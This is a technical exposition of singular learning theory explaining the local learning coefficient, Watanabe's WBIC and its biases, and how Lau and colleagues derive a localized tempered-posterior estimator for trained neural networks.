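# Estimating the local learning coefficient from a localized tempered posterior

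## The quantity to be estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss of a statistical model is around one setting of its parameters, in practice the weights of a trained neural network. Where the loss is degenerate, many small changes to the weights leave it almost unchanged, and the LLC is low. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has built on algebraic geometry since the late 1990s. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defined the coefficient locally and proposed estimating it by sampling. Researchers have since used such estimates to compare networks that fit their data about equally well, and to find when a network's internal structure changes during training.

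### Models, losses and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a compact region W of d-dimensional space. For a neural network, w lists all the weights. The data X_1, …, X_n are independent draws from a true distribution q(x), which nobody knows. The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the sample,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(X_i|w),

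and the population loss L(w) is the expectation of the same quantity under q. Ordinary machine-learning losses fit this mould. Cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood already, and mean squared error becomes one, up to constants, if the model adds Gaussian noise to the network's output.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x|w)] dx measures how far the model's distribution p(x|w) is from the true distribution q(x). It is never negative, and it is zero only where the two distributions agree. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + K(w), where S is the entropy of q. Since S does not depend on w, L and K differ only by a constant. If K reaches zero somewhere in W, the true distribution is realizable, meaning that some parameter of the model reproduces it exactly.

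A Bayesian also needs a prior φ(w), a density over parameters chosen before seeing any data. The posterior, the density after seeing the data, is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). Its normalizing constant is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the sample, and the free energy is minus the logarithm of that constant:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

A low free energy means the model, averaged over its prior, predicted the data well. The learning coefficient describes how the free energy grows with n.

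### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise, it is singular. The Fisher information matrix is the expected outer product of the gradient of the log-likelihood with itself. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, it equals the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the population loss.

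Linear regression is the standard regular case. Let y = w1x1 + w2x2 plus Gaussian noise of variance one, with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. The population loss exceeds its minimum by ½|w − w0|², so the true parameter w0 is the only minimum. Now let y = w1w2x plus the same noise, which is a linear network with a single hidden unit, and suppose that the true function is zero. The excess loss is proportional to w1²w2². Every point on either axis fits perfectly, so the parameters are not identifiable. The Fisher matrix has rank one on the axes, except at the origin, where it is zero. Watanabe lists neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models as singular, and remarks that models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular.

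The distinction matters because the classical theory rests on a Gaussian integral. Near the minimizer ŵ of the training loss the gradient vanishes, so L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), with H the Hessian. Putting this into the marginal likelihood gives

exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) · φ(ŵ) · (2π/n)^(d/2) · det(H)^(−1/2).

Taking minus the logarithm and dropping the terms that stay bounded as n grows leaves nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Each parameter adds (1/2) log n to the second term.

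If H has a zero eigenvalue, its determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume, although the true integral is finite. The quadratic term is missing along the flat direction, so higher-order terms determine how fast the integrand falls off. In one dimension, substituting w = n^(−1/4)u shows that ∫ exp(−nw⁴) dw shrinks like n^(−1/4), whereas a quadratic loss would give n^(−1/2). The parameter therefore contributes (1/4) log n to the negative log of the integral, a coefficient the determinant formula cannot produce.

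Counting only the directions in which the loss curves works if the flat directions are idle parameters that could be deleted without changing the model, but it fails in general. In *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll gives an example in which the Hessian of the loss vanishes at the minimum, so the count assigns an effective dimension of zero to a model that does change with its parameters. The Hessian of w1²w2² also vanishes where its two lines of minima cross. The count also fails at certain points in the two-parameter logistic model of test scores, which psychometricians fit routinely. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026) found in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* that the loss at these points contains a product of an item's discrimination and its distance from the respondents' abilities, which the rank of the Fisher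 matrix alone does not describe.

### The volume law

Singular learning theory measures volume instead of curvature. Let w0 be a minimizer of the population loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of all parameters in W whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For a real-analytic loss, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

with a constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and an integer m between 1 and d. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. Weighting the volume by a smooth prior that is positive on W changes only the constant. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so near-optimal parameters are more plentiful.

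Three losses in two parameters, on the square where both run from −1 to 1, illustrate the law. For w1² + w2², the loss is at most ε on a disc of radius √ε, which has area πε. Hence λ = 1 and m = 1, and λ equals d/2, as in every regular model.

For w1²w2² the condition is |w1w2| ≤ √ε, which gives a thin cross-shaped region along the two axes. Let s = √ε. In the positive quadrant, w2 can go up to 1 when w1 ≤ s and up to s/w1 when w1 > s, so the area is s + s log(1/s). The total over four quadrants is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The logarithmic term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Levine (2026) uses the same example in *Math for AI safety* to introduce the multiplicity, showing that the second parameter adds a logarithmic factor while the exponent stays the same as with one parameter.

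For w1²w2⁴ the condition is |w1|w2² ≤ s. In the positive quadrant, w1 may take any value when w2 ≤ √s and must stay below s/w2² otherwise, so the area there is 2√s − s. The whole area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The same loss arises from the one-neuron network that maps x to b·a²·x² when the true function is zero. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers the general network b·a^r·x^r, with r at least 2, and finds that its learning coefficient depends on the true function, with λ = 1/(2r) when that function is zero and λ = 1/2 for every other true function in the interior of the network's range.

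| Loss | λ | m | Share of the square within ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share within ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2.0% |

In the middle row, the volume falls by a factor of about 55 between the two tolerances. A straight line through the two points on logarithmic axes therefore has slope 0.43, which underestimates the true exponent, λ = 0.5. The difference comes from the logarithmic factor in the volume, whose effect fades so slowly that it is still present at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

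### What λ does to the free energy

Watanabe proved that the free energy of a singular model has the expansion

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where w0 minimizes the population loss and O_p(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The minimizer need not be unique. One of the theorem's conditions is that all minimizers give the same distribution, so the first term is the same whichever of them one picks.

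The volume law explains the middle terms. Replacing L_n by L and factoring out the minimum leaves the integral of exp(−n(L(w) − L(w0))), weighted by the prior. This equals n∫ exp(−nε) V(ε) dε, where V now denotes prior volume. Only tolerances ε of order 1/n contribute much. Inserting V(ε) = cε^λ gives a constant times n^(−λ), and the logarithmic factor in V multiplies this by (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of the product is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. The hard part of the proof is to show that putting the random L_n back changes only the bounded term. For this Watanabe needs relatively finite variance, which means that near the minimizers, the mean log-likelihood ratio to the optimum is at least a constant times its mean square.

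Setting λ = d/2 and m = 1 recovers BIC, except that BIC uses the loss at the fitted parameter ŵ and Watanabe's formula uses the loss at w0. In a regular model, n times the difference stays bounded (it behaves like half a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom), so the logarithmic term is unaffected. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 and often far below it. With a million samples, log n is about 13.8, and BIC would add that much to the free energy of any two-parameter model. Leaving out bounded terms, the correct addition is about 3.5 for the loss w1²w2⁴ and about 4.3 for w1²w2² (6.9 minus a log log n term of 2.6).

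The name "learning coefficient" comes from a related result. If the truth is realizable, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the Bayesian prediction is λ/n to leading order, so λ also sets the rate at which a Bayesian learner improves with data. Levine notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train real networks.

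### Why the exponent is rational

The exponent λ of V(ε) is rational, which isn't obvious from the definition but follows from resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. For an analytic loss, the theorem guarantees a change of variables w = g(u), possibly in several overlapping patches, that turns the excess loss into a single monomial u1^(2k1)···ud^(2kd) in each patch. The change of variables also multiplies the volume element by a Jacobian factor, which is |u1^(h1)···ud^(hd)| times a positive function. In one variable, the region where u^(2k) ≤ ε has weighted volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several variables, the one whose volume shrinks most slowly determines the exponent, so λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for that minimum in a single patch. Since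 the k's and h's are whole numbers, λ is rational.

Watanabe works through a three-parameter example from a small neural network with loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. One of four patches uses the substitution c = ab(bt − 1), which replaces the coordinate c with t and keeps a and b. Then ab + c becomes ab²t, the loss becomes a²b⁴(t² + 1), and the Jacobian is |ab²|. The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, half of the regular value 3/2.

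Values of λ in the mathematical literature may follow a different convention from the one used here. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and many compute it for a polynomial p when the statistician's loss is p². *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026) gives the value 1 for the polynomial xy. For the loss x²y², the value is 1/2, which agrees with the table.

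### The local version

The coefficient so far belongs to the whole parameter space. A person with a trained network has one point, w*, and wants to know about its surroundings. Lau and colleagues therefore take a closed ball B around w* in which no parameter has a lower population loss than w* itself, and measure the volume inside the ball only:

V(ε) = volume of {w in B : L(w) − L(w*) ≤ ε}.

For a small enough ball, the exponent of this volume is the local learning coefficient λ(w*), and the power of the logarithm gives a local multiplicity m(w*). The point w* must be a local minimum of the population loss, but not necessarily a global one. The definition fails at a saddle point because the loss decreases in some directions, so the volume of nearby parameters with loss at most L(w*) + ε does not go to zero as ε does. The global λ is the smallest λ(w*) over the global minimizers.

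Lau and colleagues add a condition to ensure that the log n coefficient in the ball's free energy is λ(w*): no point in the ball whose loss is as low as that of w* may have a smaller local coefficient. The loss w1²w2⁴ shows why this is needed. Near w* = (0, 0.5), the factor w2⁴ is roughly constant, so the loss behaves like w1² and λ(w*) = 1/2. All minimizers in a ball of radius 0.3 around w* have this coefficient. A ball of radius 0.6 also includes points on the line w2 = 0, which have coefficient 1/4 and dominate the integral for large n. The free energy of the larger ball therefore grows like (1/4) log n instead of (1/2) log n.

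A small enough ball always satisfies the condition, because the exponent of a neighbourhood stops changing once the neighbourhood is small. The trouble arises only with balls of a fixed size, and any practical estimator has to work at some fixed size. With the condition in force, and relatively finite variance within the ball,

F_n(B) = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O_p(1).

### Changing coordinates

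A measure of degeneracy would be of little use if reparameterizing the model changed it. In the linear network y = w1w2x, multiplying w1 by 10 and dividing w2 by 10 leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the curvature of the loss at points on the w1 axis by 100. Critics have criticized Hessian-based measures of flatness because they change under such rescalings.

The LLC does not change, and the proof that Lau and colleagues give is short. Let ψ be a smooth map with a smooth inverse between two parameter spaces, and let corresponding points have equal loss. The set of points within ε of the minimum in the new space is the image of the same set in the old one, so its volume Ṽ(ε) is the integral of |det Dψ| over the old set. On a small closed ball this determinant lies between two positive constants c1 and c2. Therefore

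c1 V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c2 V(ε),

and two functions that stay within constant factors of each other have the same exponent and the same power of the logarithm. The volumes themselves do differ at every ε. Only the limiting rate survives the change of coordinates.

The inverse has to be smooth as well. Substituting w = u³ turns the loss w² into u⁶ and changes λ from 1/2 to 1/6. This is consistent with the argument because the derivative of u³ is zero at u = 0, so no positive c1 exists. So λ(w*) depends on both the model and its parameterization, though a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves it unchanged. Two architectures that compute the same function can have different values of λ(w*).

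### Why few exact values exist

Calculating λ from its formula is difficult for two reasons. The coefficient depends on the true distribution, which is unknown outside synthetic experiments, and Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists but doesn't make it easy to find. Mathematicians have calculated λ for individual model families, including reduced-rank regression, certain mixture models and Boltzmann machines, and deep linear networks. In October 2026, Suzuki and colleagues wrote that explicit formulas exist "for only a small number of statistical models". Their paper adds one for the test-score model, covering every true distribution that the model can realize.

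For ordinary nonlinear networks, the results are mostly bounds. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a general analytic activation function. The bound equals the known coefficient when the network has a single input, but can exceed the true coefficient when it has two or more. For polynomial networks, Graziani gives an exact value, which is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. This value holds where the weights that realize the function have no degeneracy beyond those symmetries, so it does not cover the most degenerate points.

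Computer algebra does not get much further. Fadinger-Held and Windisch handled one family of polynomials in four, six and eight variables, but judged ten variables infeasible on their machine. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that returns exact local coefficients for any polynomial in two variables. It applies to two-parameter models whose divergence has a polynomial equivalent. On some of their test networks, which had at most five layers, the algorithm ran for over an hour without finishing.

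These small cases can be used to check sampling. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared their exact values with estimates from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy form of gradient descent that Lau and colleagues use as their sampler. With squared activations, the estimate for one layer was 0.677 against a true value of 3/4. For five layers it was 0.006 against 3/124, or about 0.024, an underestimate of 75 per cent. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every estimate, so the comparison is better evidence about untuned sampling than about the best that sampling can do. For a network with thousands of weights and real data, there is usually no exact value. Estimation then has to start from the free energy. Lau and colleagues began with Watanabe's WBIC, a criterion that approximates the free energy from posterior samples without knowledge of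 q.

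## How WBIC estimates the free energy from one temperature

Computing the free energy directly means integrating over the whole parameter space. Samplers are much better at estimating averages than such integrals, because they draw parameters from a posterior without calculating its normalizing constant. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) therefore estimates the free energy by averaging nL_n(w) over a flattened posterior. To leading order, the right amount of flattening depends only on the number of data points.

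### One average that equals the free energy

Raising the likelihood to a power β gives a tempered posterior, with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). β is called the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. At β = 1 the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior, and at β = 0 it is the prior. For β between 0 and 1, it favours parameters with low loss about as strongly as an ordinary posterior from nβ samples would.

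Write E_β for an average over the tempered posterior, and define a free energy for every β:

F_n(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

At β = 0 the integral is the total mass of the prior, which is one, so F_n(0) = 0. At β = 1 it is the marginal likelihood, so F_n(1) is the free energy F_n. Differentiating with respect to β brings a factor nL_n(w) down from the exponent, and dividing by the integral turns the result into an average:

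F_n′(β) = E_β[nL_n(w)].

Differentiating again gives F_n″(β) = −Var_β[nL_n(w)], where Var_β is the variance over the same tempered posterior. The variance is positive unless L_n is constant, so the average loss strictly decreases as β increases.

The curve F_n(β) climbs from 0 to F_n over an interval of length one, so its mean slope is F_n. By the mean value theorem, the slope equals F_n at some β* strictly between 0 and 1, and because the slope keeps falling, there is only one such point. This is Watanabe's Theorem 3:

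F_n = E_β*[nL_n(w)].

The equation is exact for every n, but β* depends on the model, the prior, the true distribution and the sample, so nobody knows it in advance. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, describe β* geometrically as the value at which the tempered posterior is equally far, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the prior and from the ordinary posterior. Both divergences are generally intractable, so this description doesn't usually give a way to compute β*.

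An older method, thermodynamic integration, avoids the problem by estimating the slope at many temperatures and integrating from β = 0 to β = 1. This requires a sampling run at each temperature. Friel and colleagues found that it took about eleven times as long as WBIC in a logistic regression on 532 medical records.

### Where 1/log n comes from

Suppose for a moment that the sample is so large that L_n and L coincide, and that the prior volume within ε of the minimum is cε^λ. Under the tempered posterior, the excess loss ε then has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). Substituting t = nβε turns this into t^(λ−1) exp(−t), a gamma density, whose mean is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ. The average of nε is therefore λ/β, and

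E_β[nL(w)] = nL(w0) + λ/β.

The free energy is nL(w0) + λ log n to the same order. The two expressions agree when 1/β = log n, for any λ. Watanabe therefore defines WBIC as E_β[nL_n(w)] at β = 1/log n, which we can estimate with a single sampling run.

Theorem 4 covers the real situation, in which L_n is random. Let β = β0/log n for a positive constant β0. Under the conditions that give the free-energy expansion, including relatively finite variance,

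E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w0) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + O_p(1).

Here U_n is a random variable that depends on the sample, has mean zero, and approaches a Gaussian in distribution as n grows. At β0 = 1 the first two terms are nL_n(w0) + λ log n, as in the free energy, and the random term is of order √(log n).

The randomness also moves the ideal temperature. Watanabe derives

β* = (1/log n) · (1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms),

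so for λ = 5 and n = 10⁵, a value of U_n = 1 shifts β* by about 9 per cent. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) credits Watanabe with an exact equality at 1/log n, but equality holds exactly only at β*. The gap can be wide in small samples. For a linear regression on 42 specimens of pine, Friel and colleagues put β* at about 0.19, whereas 1/log 42 is 0.267.

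### How the noise enters

Watanabe proves Theorem 4 in the coordinates that resolution of singularities supplies. In each patch the excess population loss is a monomial, u^(2k) for short, and the excess training loss is

u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n,

where ξ_n is a random function that behaves like a Gaussian process for large n. Relatively finite variance is the condition that gives the noise its factor u^k, so that the noise shrinks like the square root of the excess loss.

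Now multiply by nβ and set t = nβu^(2k), as in the noise-free calculation. The exponent of the tempered posterior becomes

−t + √(βt) ξ_n(u).

At β = 1 the noise is as large as the signal, and no amount of data changes that. At β = β0/log n, the factor √β goes to zero and the noise becomes a small perturbation, so Watanabe can expand its exponential as 1 + √(βt) ξ_n(u) and ignore the rest. The 1 gives the ratio Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) again, and with it the term λ/β. The next piece gives

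U_n = −Θ Γ(λ+½) / (√(2λ) Γ(λ)),

where Θ is a weighted average of the noise, with the sign of u^k attached, over the most degenerate minimizers. If the true distribution is realizable, the noise at each minimizer has variance 2. Since Γ(λ+½)/Γ(λ) is always below √λ, the variance of U_n is then below 1. In the unrealizable case Watanabe gives no such bound.

The multiplicity m drops out of the main terms. Both the normalizing integral and the integral of nL_n contain the factor (log nβ)^(m−1), which cancels when one divides them. WBIC therefore has nothing to match the term −(m−1) log log n in the free energy, and for m above 1 it exceeds the free energy by about (m−1) log log n, up to the random term and a bounded remainder. The multiplicity survives in that remainder, where it can still be noticeable. For the loss w1²w2² on the square, with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, the noise-free average of nβ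 times the excess loss is very nearly

1/2 − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

With β = 1/log n this is 0.41 at n = 10⁵ and 0.45 at n = 10⁹.

### From the free energy to λ

Approximating the free energy requires β0 = 1. At β0 = 2, for instance, the average contains only half the penalty λ log n. Estimating λ alone leaves more freedom, because the person computing the average knows β and can multiply by it:

β (E_β[nL_n(w)] − nL_n(w0)) = λ + U_n √(λβ/2) + O_p(β).

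The left side tends to λ for any fixed β0. Because it contains the unknown w0, one has to either substitute the loss at a known parameter or cancel the term by subtracting averages at two temperatures. We write λ̂ for the left side, ignoring that substitution. The leading random error of λ̂ is U_n √(λβ/2), and the table gives its size at β = 1/log n when U_n = 1. In the realizable case, U_n = 1 is more than one standard deviation of U_n.

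| True λ | n = 10³ | n = 10⁵ | n = 10⁷ | n = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The error shrinks very slowly as n grows. For λ = 5, increasing n from 10⁵ to 10⁹ reduces it from 0.47 to 0.35. Halving it requires quadrupling log n, which means increasing n from 10⁵ to 10²⁰. A longer sampling run does not reduce this error, because U_n is a property of the dataset and every correct sampler gives the same value. The relative error shrinks as 1/√λ, so at n = 10⁵ it is about 9 per cent for λ = 5 and 0.9 per cent for λ = 500.

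Theorem 4 also assumes exact averages over the tempered posterior. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) rederives WBIC in terms of statistical physics, with λ/β as a thermal energy, and explicitly states the assumption that the sampler has reached equilibrium at the chosen temperature. If the sampler has not reached equilibrium, the estimate has an additional error that the table does not include.

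Simulations show that convergence is slow at small n. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) uses the fact that the derivative of the posterior mean of nL_n(w) with respect to β is minus its posterior variance. Differentiating the formula in Theorem 4 shows that β²Var_β[nL_n(w)] also tends to λ, with half the leading random error of λ̂. The paper tests this estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, for which λ = 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated datasets, the mean estimate improved from 0.835 at n = 50 to 0.764 at n = 1,000. The standard deviation stayed at 0.14, although the 1/√(log n) rate alone would have reduced it by a quarter.

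Some of that spread may come from the sampler, since a variance is sensitive to outlying draws. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) reports an extreme case for a four-component mixture whose true learning coefficient was 1.25. On one dataset, the variance-based estimate was 4.07, which the paper attributes to anomalous draws. An estimator that used the mean of the loss instead of its variance gave 1.59 from the same run.

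### When the random term vanishes

U_n is zero for many models. If one of the coordinates u_j that attain the minimum defining λ has an odd k_j and can take both signs, then u^k changes sign with u_j, and to leading order the noise on one side of zero cancels the noise on the other. Watanabe calls a model odd if this happens in every patch that determines λ and m, and shows that U_n = 0 for odd models. Regular models are odd, and so is reduced-rank regression whatever the true distribution. The three-parameter network with loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ is even because the coordinate that sets λ = 3/4 enters the loss to the fourth power and so has k = 2.

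A one-parameter model makes the difference visible. Suppose that the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has the same variance and an unknown mean a. Let z be √n times the sample mean, a standard normal variable. The excess training loss, times n, is

na²/2 − √n·az.

The noise term is odd in a, so its leading effect cancels. Now allow only non-negative means. Watanabe notes that this is equivalent to writing the mean as b², with b unrestricted. The excess becomes

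nb⁴/2 − √n·b²z,

in which b and −b feel the same noise. Here λ = 1/4, and with a flat prior on b the formula for U_n gives −0.68z. At n = 10⁵ the estimate is then roughly 0.25 − 0.07z. One standard deviation is more than a quarter of the true value, even though the dataset is large and the model has a single parameter.

Odd parity is hard to verify for a neural network because checking it requires the same resolution of singularities as calculating λ exactly. A careful user would therefore have to allow for a non-zero U_n.

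### The regular case

In a regular model WBIC should reproduce BIC, and a short calculation confirms that it does. For large n the tempered posterior is approximately Gaussian around the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ, with covariance H⁻¹/(nβ), where H is the Hessian of the loss. The average of (n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) under this Gaussian is d/(2β), since each of the d directions contributes 1/(2β). Hence

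E_β[nL_n(w)] ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + d/(2β),

and at β = 1/log n the right side is BIC. Watanabe's Theorem 5 states that the difference between WBIC and BIC goes to zero in probability, whether or not the true distribution is realizable.

Theorem 5 measures the loss relative to its value at ŵ, whereas Theorem 4 uses its value at w0. After multiplying by n, these two values differ by half a chi-squared variable, which is negligible for free energies but matters for λ̂. In a realizable regular model the difference averages d/2, so subtracting nL_n(w0) leaves (d/2)(log n − 1) on average. This makes λ̂ too low by a fraction 1/log n, or 9 per cent at n = 10⁵. Subtracting nL_n(ŵ) instead removes this bias.

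The effect appears in Watanabe's own experiment, which fitted reduced-rank regressions with six inputs and six outputs to 100 datasets of 500 samples. The true matrix had rank 3. Matrices of that rank form a 27-dimensional family, so λ = 13.5 and λ log n is 83.9. The average of WBIC minus nL_n(w0) was 71.1, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Half a chi-squared variable with 27 degrees of freedom has mean 13.5 and standard deviation 3.7, so subtracting it from λ log n gives a predicted average of 70.4 and the observed spread. Dividing 71.1 by log 500 gives an estimate of 11.4 for λ, well below 13.5. The shortfall did not harm model selection, because competing ranks have similar shortfalls, and WBIC picked rank 3 in all 100 datasets.

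### The bias at finite n, and its sign

Papers on WBIC use opposite sign conventions. Watanabe averages nL_n(w), the negative log-likelihood, and compares the result with the free energy. Friel et al. and Imai average the log-likelihood and compare the result with the log marginal likelihood, so a WBIC that they report as too high is too low in Watanabe's convention.

Friel and colleagues mostly found that WBIC overestimated the log marginal likelihood. For the two pine regressions, the true values were −310.1 and −301.7, and WBIC gave −308.3 and −299.8. This fits the temperatures above, since 0.267 is higher than β* and the tempered posterior therefore sits at losses that are too low. For one of the logistic regressions, with a vague prior, WBIC gave −251.5, while a standard Laplace approximation gave −257.3. But with a more informative prior on the pine data, WBIC was too low for both models,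 by 3.8 and 4.6.

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified a constant that contributes to the bias. In Watanabe's sign,

E[WBIC] = E[nL_n(w0)] + λ log n − ν + o(1),

where the outer expectation runs over datasets and ν is the singular fluctuation, a positive quantity evaluated here at β = 1/log n. One can estimate it from the same tempered posterior as β/2 times the sum, over data points, of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w). In the normal-mean model ν is 1/2, which is the average of n(L_n(w0) − L_n(ŵ)) with d = 1. Imai's correction subtracts the estimate of ν from the log-likelihood version of WBIC. In Watanabe's version one adds it, as Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, describe.

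The correction improved the estimates in all of Imai's numerical examples. For the first pine regression, it moved WBIC from −308.09 to −310.10, almost exactly the true value. For the normal mixture with n = 200, it moved WBIC from −287.81 to −288.40, which closed a little over half of the gap to the Monte Carlo value of −288.84.

Imai proved a formula for the bias of WBIC relative to the two leading terms of the free energy, nL_n(w0) + λ log n. The free energy has further terms that depend on m and on the prior, so the bias relative to the log marginal likelihood can be different. The normal-mean model shows the size of this difference, because Friel and colleagues give exact formulas for both WBIC and the log marginal likelihood. With n = 1,000 and a normal prior centred on the sample mean, WBIC overestimates the log marginal likelihood by 1.15 if the prior variance is 10, and subtracting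 1/2 reduces the error. If the prior variance is 1, the overestimate is only 0.02, and subtracting 1/2 turns it into an underestimate of 0.48.

The correction also does not remove U_n, which has mean zero. Hayashi and colleagues show that the random term in Theorem 4 and Imai's constant come from the same fluctuation in the training loss, but Imai's formula includes only the expectation of that fluctuation. They add that neither the fluctuation nor U_n can be calculated directly from the data and the model, so a user with one dataset cannot subtract the random error.

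The estimate of λ can be accurate even when WBIC estimates the marginal likelihood poorly. In the normal-mean model with n = 50, widening the prior variance from 10 to 1,000 raises WBIC's overestimate of the log marginal likelihood from about 1.2 to 3.5, because the free energy grows with the log of the prior's width while the tempered average hardly changes. The same change moves λ̂, measured from the loss at the sample mean, from 0.496 to 0.500, and the true value is 0.5.

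## Writing down the local estimator

WBIC averages over the whole parameter space, which suits a small statistical model but not a trained network. A sampler would have to find the best parameters anywhere in a space of millions of dimensions, and the answer would not be specific to the network at hand. Lau and colleagues adapted the method to the neighbourhood of one trained parameter w*. Their estimator is

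λ̂ = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is an average over a tempered posterior that a Gaussian term holds near w*.

Lau and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint in 2023. According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), that version showed that the method recovers the true coefficient in two-parameter toy models and gives similar values on repeated runs with about two million parameters. Furman and Lau then tested the same formula on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues included such tests in their 2024 revision and published the paper in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

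### From a ball to a Gaussian

The derivation starts with the free energy of a small ball B around w*,

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

This is an exact definition. For large n it equals nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n, plus smaller terms. Solving for the coefficient gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator:

(F_n(B) − nL_n(w*)) / log n.

The first approximation is already here, because the smaller terms shrink only after division by log n. At n = 50,000 the multiplicity term lowers the result by 0.22 for each unit of m above one. The bounded term can do more damage, since it may grow with the number of parameters. Take a regular model with d parameters, a loss of curvature one in every direction, and a prior density of one near w*. If w* minimizes the training loss, the Gaussian integral gives

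F_n(B) − nL_n(w*) ≈ (d/2) log(n/2π).

At n = 50,000, dividing by log n gives 0.83 × d/2, so the idealized estimator is 17 per cent too low even with the exact free energy.

In practice, F_n(B) can't be computed for a large network because it is an integral over too many dimensions, and a sampler would also have to stay inside the ball. Lau and colleagues therefore replace both the ball and the prior with a single Gaussian factor, exp(−(γ/2)|w − w*|²), where the localization strength γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from w*. The sampler then needs only an extra term that pulls it towards w*. This second approximation changes the quantity being estimated, because parameters outside the ball now count a little and those near its edge count less. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the log n coefficient of the new free energy is still λ(w*) under suitable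 conditions on γ.

### From the free energy to an average

The next step replaces the new free energy with a local version of WBIC. The localized tempered posterior has density

p(w | w*, β, γ) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

The inverse temperature β multiplies the loss but not the Gaussian term, just as WBIC tempers the likelihood but not the prior. The local WBIC is the average of nL_n(w) under this density at β = 1/log n. Lau and colleagues state that Watanabe's proofs extend directly to it, so the average and the Gaussian-weighted free energy share their first two terms, nL_n(w*) and a multiple of log n. Replacing one with the other is the third approximation, since they differ by a random term of order √(log n) and by smaller terms.

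Subtracting nL_n(w*) from the average and dividing by log n, which is the same as multiplying by β, gives the formula for λ̂. In the regular example the 17 per cent shortfall disappears, because the average exceeds nL_n(w*) by d/(2β), as it does for WBIC, apart from a small effect of γ.

The theory assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss. In practice, we find w* by approximately minimizing the training loss, so we use the same data to find w* and to measure the loss around it. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments.

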